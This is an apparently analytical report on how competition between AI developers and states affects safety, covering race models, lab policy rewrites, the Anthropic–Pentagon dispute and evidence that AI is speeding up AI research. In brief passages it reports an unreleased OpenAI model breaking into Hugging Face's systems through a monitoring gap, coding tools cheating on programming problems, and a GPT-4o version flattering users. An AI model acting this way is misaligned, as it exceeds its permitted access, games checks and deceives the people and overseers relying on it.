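Adding teams usually raises the risk, because the best and second-best teams tend to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1). With μ and *e* both at 1 and all capabilities public, going from two teams to five halves the average gap, from a third to a sixth, and raises the average risk from 67% to 83%.

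Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 10 and *e* at 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. But according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, giving each company more resources could improve safety in some markets, especially those with few companies,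 because each could then invest in both.

### What changes when the race has many rounds?

Real developers make decisions about safety repeatedly, and they can copy each other. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a race of many rounds in which a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs money and moves the developer forward at speed 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, *v*, but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. The probability of a setback is *p* for a developer that always plays UNSAFE and *p*/2 for one that plays it half the time. Developers earn a small income in each round, and there is a large prize at the end.

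Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to imitate whoever is doing well rather than calculate the best strategy. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

Suppose two developers are close to a final prize that is worth far more than the income they earn along the way. If both are safe, each gets half the prize. If both are unsafe, they also split it and reach it *v* times as fast, but each has a probability *p* of losing its share. Per unit of time, both do better by being safe when 1/2 > (1 − *p*) × *v*/2, or *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. If *v* is 1.5, this means the risk must be above 33%.

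Safe behaviour spreads only at a much higher risk than that. A safe developer gets 1/2 against another safe one and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets *v* against a safe one and *v*/2 against an unsafe one, both multiplied by 1 − *p*. Imitation favours safety only when the safe developer's total is higher, so 1/2 > (1 − *p*) × 3*v*/2, or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*), a risk above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers come to behave unsafely even though all of them would earn more if all were safe. With five developers in each race, the 78% threshold rises to 94%.

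Below 33%, unsafe development earns developers the most as a group, and Han and colleagues warn that forcing them to be safe would do harm. But they count only the developers' earnings. People who would suffer from an accident without a share of the prize could reasonably still want safety rules.

When the prize is many rounds away, the income earned during the race matters more, and the safe and copying strategies do much better. At a risk of 60%, unsafe developers take over in a short race but not in a long one. Beliefs about timing could therefore matter as much as the technology. A government that expects AGI in two years has more reason to cut safety than one that expects it in twenty, even if both see the same systems.

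Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a game of this kind for money and analysed the choices of 338 participants. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but unsafe moves added to the risk that the winner would lose everything. A winner who had made only unsafe moves faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on the group.

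The two preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were about as unsafe as people facing 60%, and those who liked gambling were no more unsafe than the rest. The clearest pattern in later analysis was that, when the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of that participant now playing unsafe were over 80% higher if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. These patterns do not prove that one unsafe move causes the next, because a player's earlier moves influence the opponent's. But they are consistent with people matching a rival's risk-taking more than they weigh the risks.

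### Do the conclusions survive more realistic assumptions?

All these models assume that safety slows a developer down. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, states cut alignment (work on making AI do what its makers intend) to the bare minimum only if that work holds back capability. Often it does not. Militaries don't want drones that attack the wrong side, for instance. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the Armstrong paper, one commenter pointed out that developers need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world.

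Suppose, then, that the first 0.4 of safety does not slow a team down. No team gains speed by going below 0.4, so a leader with a gap of 0.3 can raise its safety to 0.7 without falling behind. The risk falls to 30% whether enmity is 0.5 or 1, so more enmity does not always mean more danger. If the teams are tied at full enmity, the risk is 60% instead of 100%. Competition still reduces any safety that slows a team down, such as months of testing for a rare failure that customers would never notice.

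Racing can also reduce safety even if no one cuts a safety budget. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if developers replace their systems twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work before a more capable one arrives.

The assumption that disaster strikes everyone matters more than it may seem. If a careful loser suffers as much as a careless winner, its caution does not protect it. Dziuda says this is why companies in her model may race even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. If a disaster instead ruins only the winner's project, and the loser then collects the prize safely, waiting becomes more attractive and the leader can choose a safety level of (1 + *d*)/(1 + *e*). With a gap of 0.3, the risk drops from 40% to 13% when enmity is 0.5, and from 70% to 35% when it is 1. A small gap and high enmity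 are still bad, but much less so. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies may even wait too long, hoping to learn from their rivals' experiments.

Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that in a short race it made little difference whether a setback also hurt safe rivals. In their model, a safe developer who loses the race gets almost nothing anyway, so it has little to lose from a disaster. Whether shared harm matters depends on how much the loser would have if the winner's disaster left it unharmed. The original model therefore fits a loss of control over superintelligence, which could hurt everyone, better than a faulty drone fleet, which mostly endangers its owner. It may even be too optimistic about shared dangers, because it ignores accidents by teams that end up losing. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause disasters too,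 both sides became less careful, since each got only part of the benefit of its own caution.

A state has more than one decision maker. In the United States, companies choose most of the precautions, while the government worries about China. An American company could be a year ahead of every Chinese developer but level with an American rival. Slowing down would let that rival pull ahead, so the company would take no extra precautions despite its lead over China. A rule binding both companies could change that, because they could then slow down together until China came close. Bueno de Mesquita thinks companies may sometimes support industry-wide rules for this reason.

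Enmity also depends on who is deciding within a government. A minister who would lose office if China won, but who could share the blame for an accident, may accept more risk than the public would. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do. In their model, a democracy then lowers its safety when it races against an autocracy. The assumption rests on evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, which is a rough guide to how they would treat a risk that few voters understand.

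## Has competition already reduced safety margins?

Competition has clearly changed what AI companies promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety policies so that some of their precautions depend on what rivals do. It is harder to show that competition has made companies test less carefully, and in the second half of 2026 several developers gave up time, money or capability to reduce risks.

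Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought in 2025 that competition had already begun to reduce safety margins. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that developers will cut corners because AI is hard to make safe and being first has benefits. He considers this uncontroversial, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

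### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The clause lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

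The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards but does not itself lower them. Its test of overall risk is weak because, once one company has released a dangerous system, a second release may add much less danger than the first. Several companies could therefore lower their safeguards in turn, and each could truthfully report that it had made little difference. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the test.

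Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not keep risk acceptably low. The policy had previously matched levels of capability with required safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic explicitly gave competition as a reason. In the July text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company blames "a collective action problem" in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one developer paused and the others carried on. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive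 told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Some of the other reasons would have applied even to a company with no competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were low-risk, but the tests did not show that they were high-risk either. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND's highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" for anyone.

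Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, it will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing catastrophic risk, it will delay if necessary to match their safety. The first promise resembles the leader's choice in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case.

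The rewrite left Anthropic's existing safeguards in place. The company says it will maintain or improve its protections against the use of its models to make biological weapons, and it must now publish regular reports on its models' risks. It gave up a promise about the future before that promise became hard to keep.

### Has testing become shorter?

Brundage's evidence on testing comes mostly from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models. By 2025, these typically described external testing lasting a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a model back for many months.

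He accepts that companies got faster partly because they got better at testing. But he argues that if this were the whole explanation, they would also be fixing more of the faults they knew about or could easily have found. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding tools cheated on programming problems.

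This is a reasonable argument, but it does not isolate the effect of competition. Newer models do more and have many more users, so people may find more faults even if testing is as good as before. A company might also rush to earn revenue sooner, even if no rival is close behind.

The missing safety reports are ambiguous for the same reason. Particle News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* notes that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one. OpenAI's stated reason was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The Decoder mentions reports from the same period that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Both fit Brundage's account, but OpenAI did not attribute either to competition.

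Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later admitted that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The safety margin was evidently too thin, but a company can misjudge which experiments are dangerous without being in a race, and OpenAI did not blame its rivals.

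The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), so the report is weak evidence until the facts are settled.

### What have developers given up for safety?

OpenAI's response to the breach delayed its work and used additional computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), by August the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. Many experiments with Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20%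 as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety case before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

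OpenAI's two-week delay shows that it did not care only about speed, but the delay was short and followed an embarrassing accident. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, since customers are unlikely to trust a developer whose models break into other companies.

Anthropic has limited who can use its most dangerous capabilities. Its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, says the two share the same underlying model. The public can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. This reduces misuse without giving up much revenue, so a company can afford this precaution even in a close race.

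In October Anthropic also gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI kept the right to redact confidential information and to ask for delays in publication.

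These evaluators make it harder for a company to cut back on safety without anyone noticing, though they do not slow development. Competition limits how much they can tell the public. When METR reported in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. According to The Next Web, the model scored 81% on a hacking test but would have scored 90.5% with that material, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had over Kimi K3. The choice made particular sense because anyone can download the model, and Moonshot cannot withdraw downloaded copies once someone misuses them.

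Moonshot's decision counts against the idea that whoever is behind will always cut safety first. It is only one case, though, and it probably cost the company little revenue, because most customers don't want a model for hacking.

### Rules that might cost the lead over China

The Trump administration has presented deregulation as a way to win the AI race. Rendall and colleagues quote its promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The clearest example of a precaution dropped for this reason dates from May 2026, when Trump scrapped a draft executive order that would have made AI companies submit their models for a government safety review. David Sacks and others had persuaded him that a 90-day review was too strict and would give Chinese competitors an advantage, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026),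 a reprint of a New York Times report. Sacks, a venture capitalist, ran the administration's AI policy until he left in 2026.

A ninety-day review would have delayed a model's release, but the developer could have trained the next model in the meantime. The review would therefore have shortened the American lead, which officials believe is about six months, by less than ninety days, unless companies depended on early sales to pay for their research.

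The administration changed its mind within months. The hacking skills of the first version of Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in the spring, alarmed officials. In June the government barred foreigners from using it, including some of the engineers who built it, and lifted the ban two weeks later. In August it told the leading developers that it would review new models to make sure they could not help people make biological weapons or break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review exempts open models, including many Chinese ones. China was no less a rival than in May, so fear of an accident or attack can sometimes outweigh fear of losing the lead.

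The Pentagon has also reduced its capacity to test weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, to be cut from 94 staff to about 46. He said this would save money and get weapons to troops faster. The cuts affect the testing of all weapons, including AI-enabled ones, but they came during a general reduction in the federal workforce, so they are weak evidence that a race with China has reduced safety margins.

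In the New York Times report, an official boasted that the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. This is a better sign of haste over AI, because four days is little time to find out how a new model behaves in military use, unless the Pentagon had tested it beforehand.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He wanted the military to move faster than adversaries such as China in integrating AI into everything it does, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

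On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept. According to Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Hegseth threatened to end a $200 million contract, declare the company a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The last two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

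Hegseth argued that the government decides how to use its weapons, and pointed out that Raytheon does not tell the military whom to fire its missiles at. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that company restrictions slow the United States down and create openings for its rivals. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The reliability argument is about safety margins, because it concerns whether the technology is ready.

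The Pentagon and Anthropic may have been closer to agreement than they sounded. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, told Pirate Wires that a space-based missile shield would have about 90 seconds to see, target and shoot down a missile, too little time to rely on people. By his account, Anthropic was open to this use of its AI. On 4 March he wrote to the company that "we are very close here", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

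Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms on 26 February, and the government began punishing it the next day. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

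The order proved hard to carry out. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to "stand by" because they did not have to remove anything for now. A Pentagon official called the pause temporary and said the overall ban was absolute. Officials also said the military had replaced Claude in nearly all the classified systems that once used it. But the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was still using Mythos to look for weaknesses in American and foreign networks. One recently departed official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

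The courts have disagreed, partly because Hegseth had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She wrote of the government's evidence that "the record is slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

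On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and that this could endanger military operations whatever the company's motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law was about sabotage and deception, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own conditions. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still going on in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

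Other companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms by 1 May, according to a New York Times article that Currier (2026) quotes. The limits that Anthropic wanted in its contract now depend on the law and the Pentagon's own rules. This removes one check on reckless military use of AI, though it does not show that such use has occurred. Suppliers have also seen that refusing can cost them business. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

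### Rivalry with China, commercial rivalry or haste?

The safety review that Trump scrapped in May applied to every American developer, so no company would lose ground to a domestic competitor by obeying it. Rivalry with China therefore explains his decision better than commercial rivalry among American companies does, though people who dislike regulation for other reasons also have an incentive to bring up China.

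Commercial rivalry explains Anthropic's new safety policy better than rivalry with China does. The policy refers to competitors in general, and Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so the company would have had much the same reason to change its policy if China had no AI industry. Rivalry with China may still have contributed indirectly, by making governments less willing to regulate. Anthropic complained that governments had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety, and a government rule is the obvious way to stop companies from weakening their safety measures to compete with each other.

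Concern about foreign rivals explains the exception for the NSA much better than it explains the Pentagon's ban. Axios reported in March that some officials believed the United States was probably 6 to 12 months ahead in using AI for defence, and that Anthropic was a big reason why. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that Washington had not declared any Chinese AI company a supply chain risk. A government that thought only about China would probably have kept Claude and continued negotiating.

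A struggle over who controls military AI fits the ban better, and personal hostility may have made that struggle worse. A New York Times summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources describe in detail the failed talks between Anthropic and DOD* attributes the collapse to "strong personalities, mutual dislike and a rival company." Commercial rivalry mattered because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. But Anthropic kept its limits, so competition does not always force a company to give way.

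Competition may explain the shorter tests, the missing report and the gap in OpenAI's monitoring, but so may plain haste, since a company with no rivals might have done the same to save money or reach customers sooner. The best evidence would come from a developer that gained a large lead. If it then spent several extra months on testing, competition had probably been limiting that work, whereas if it kept up the same pace, haste was the more likely cause. Anthropic has promised to slow down in roughly that situation, so its conduct could one day provide that evidence.

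## How could a small lead in AI become a decisive one?

A developer with a lead can use it to do extra testing or to get further ahead. The best American models are only months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and a few months at the current level of AI would not let the United States disarm or dominate China. People who expect a decisive lead think a small one will grow. AI might speed up AI research so much that rivals cannot catch up. It might also let one country's economy outgrow all the others, or produce a single weapon that no rival can withstand.

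### What if AI speeds up AI research?

According to the argument about research, AI systems take over more and more of the work of improving AI, so research goes faster. Faster research produces better systems, which speed up research again. The first developer to reach this feedback loop would then pull away before any other could reach it. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought which holds that any gap could only grow from then on.

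Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he wrote, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", because AI could go from roughly human-level to far better than people in that time. His claim depends on such an explosion happening and on the follower staying months behind throughout it.

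The last step is the weakest, because a follower can use AI to speed up its own research and can also copy the leader. Suppose instead that the follower keeps working at the old pace, and that the leader is six months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make its research five times as fast. The follower needs six months to reach the level where the leader's speed-up began. In that time the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 30 months, so its lead, measured at the old pace, grows from six months to two and a half years.

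The evaluator METR found that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months up to early 2025. On that trend, a model six months ahead could handle tasks nearly twice as long, and one 30 months ahead could handle tasks about 20 times as long.

What happens next depends on the follower:

| What the follower does | Gap after 6 months (old months) | Gap after 12 months (old months) |
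|---|---|---|
| Keeps working at the old pace | 30 | 54 |
| Speeds up threefold on reaching the level where the leader's speed-up began | 30 | 42 |
| Speeds up fivefold on reaching that level | 30 | 30 |
| Copies all the leader's work two months late | 10 | 10 |
| Speeds up fivefold at the same time as the leader | 6 | 6 |

If both sides speed up together, perhaps because they can buy the same AI tools, the follower needs only about five weeks to cover the original gap. Rendall and colleagues also cite several writers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A follower that steals a finished model skips all the research that went into it, but still needs enough chips to run it. China has far fewer chips than the United States, so a threefold speed-up may be a better guess for a Chinese developer than a fivefold one.

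In the table, the leader's pace stays constant after the first jump, but the case for a decisive lead is stronger if progress keeps accelerating. Suppose the first new generation of models takes six months to develop, and each later generation takes 20% less time than the one before. A follower that does the same things six months later starts out one generation behind. After two years the leader has finished seven generations and the follower four, even though the follower is still only six months behind. But if discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at making them, each generation takes longer than the last, and the same six-month delay matters less over time.

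### Is AI research already speeding up?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

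The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to tests than other companies'.

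METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up in AI R&D at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, with Anthropic's redactions, the published index is only part of the case in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

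Doubling the pace of progress may have taken far more than twice as much research labour, according to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods. If each used to account for half of all progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).

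Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, but this is weak confirmation because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, although AI was much weaker then.

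Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly. But if a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the pace, as in her arithmetic, the need for experiments can cancel much of the gain. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI at the research group Forethought, thinks the findings are strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He argues that a doubling of the pace without faster growth in compute rules out the strictest theories of bottlenecks, but that a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. He thinks an intelligence explosion "could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which is less than the fivefold pace in the example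 above.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures put AI's contribution five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect that in 2027 an AI company will be able to do better with only AIs as researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

Part of the speed-up may have a more ordinary cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and that nobody credited AI researchers for it. Anthropic's speed-up may be the same jump a year later. If so, it is a single increase in pace, and there is no reason to expect another. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz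 (2026) answers the related argument that Anthropic made a one-off leap with its Mythos model by noting that the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once METR added recent unreleased models. That is evidence against a one-off leap, but it does not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, in which progress stays at a faster pace after one increase.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warns that overall progress will probably rise more slowly than the use of AI agents, because research has many potential bottlenecks and people still choose what to work on.

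OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, shows that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. The results varied by task, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous reader of OpenAI's charts noted that researchers' use of AI had risen by about 900% since July and that they were changing far more lines of code, but that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This could reflect a shortage of compute for experiments, or it could mean that researchers were running fewer, better experiments.

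In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks forecasters rely too much on tests with clear right answers. He calculates that extrapolating from test scores gives AI an 80% chance of completing a task that would take a person 26.7 hours. OpenAI's records of real work imply that the task would have to be 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. This gap seriously weakens forecasts that treat test results as a measure of useful work. It matters less for the claim that AI speeds up research, because an agent that often fails can still save a lot of time if people can quickly spot its failures and let it try again. Naam's figures also come from OpenAI and Google, while Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be further ahead.

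AI is probably speeding up AI research already, at least at Anthropic, but the public evidence does not show that this speedup leads to further speedups. If research moves at twice its old pace, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace, and at 1.4 times it equals a little over eight months. Neither lead is close to the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. In an early pitch to investors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Chinese developers were still only months behind in late 2026, although the gap had recently widened.

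The estimates already affect Anthropic's obligations. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that at least doubles the pace of progress, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. It may therefore soon have to decide whether to keep its promise to delay development if it has a significant lead.

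### Could one economy outgrow the rest?

A country could also become dominant by growing much faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone. Davidson considered this in a 2025 essay for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* Today a country cannot quickly double its skilled workforce. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, a country could build more of them in its factories, and they could build more factories. The economy would grow faster as it got bigger, and the country could eventually outspend all its rivals on weapons.

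The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If its economy doubled every year while other economies grew by 3%, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined after two years. If the other economies also began doubling every year, but started one year later, the US share would rise to about 39% and stay there. As with AI research, a short delay matters much more if growth keeps accelerating.

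In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. Although better software can spread within hours, a power station or a chip factory takes years to build.

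The weakest assumption in this argument is that other countries would be unable or unwilling to stop the leader or follow it. The leader would need an enormous number of chips and robots, and no country makes all the parts. The most advanced machines for printing chips come from the Netherlands, Taiwan makes a large share of the chips, and China processes most of the world's rare earth metals, which are needed for the magnets in robots' motors. Any of these suppliers could refuse to sell to a country that was about to dominate it. Other countries would also see thousands of new factories being built, which would give them more time to react than they would have in a race entirely inside data centres.

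The country with the best AI might not benefit most. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state could gain an advantage by spreading AGI through its economy rather than developing it first. China's manufacturing industry is much larger than America's, so it might build robots faster even with slightly worse models. The United States would have a better chance of gaining the advantage if AI mostly improved AI software, since that depends on models and chips.

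### Could a single invention be enough?

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND discuss a faster route, the sudden emergence of a "wonder weapon". Their example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems that it could disable an enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace. Amadori and colleagues list other proposed candidates, including drone swarms, new biological weapons, missile defences that could defeat a nuclear attack, and "fog-of-war machines" that would make battlefield information impossible to trust.

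A country could take this route with only a brief lead in AI. Its AI would have to invent the weapon, and its armed forces would have to produce enough of it, learn to use it and strike successfully before the enemy found a defence or built its own. Turning the invention into a weapon that works on a large scale is the step most likely to fail, because a military cannot fully rehearse an attack on another country's defences and large preparations are hard to keep secret. Mitre and Predd themselves note that technological breakthroughs have rarely produced weapons with an immediate decisive effect, and that how well a military adopts a technology has usually mattered more than who invented it. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, and they are also the main obstacle to any new weapon being decisive.

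### What did Claude Mythos give its holders?

Hacking has provided the closest test of this idea so far. When Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about forty other organisations so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

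The US government treated Mythos as a strategic asset. It briefly banned foreign users, and the NSA relied on the model. For a time, a few American organisations had an unusually powerful hacking tool that China lacked.

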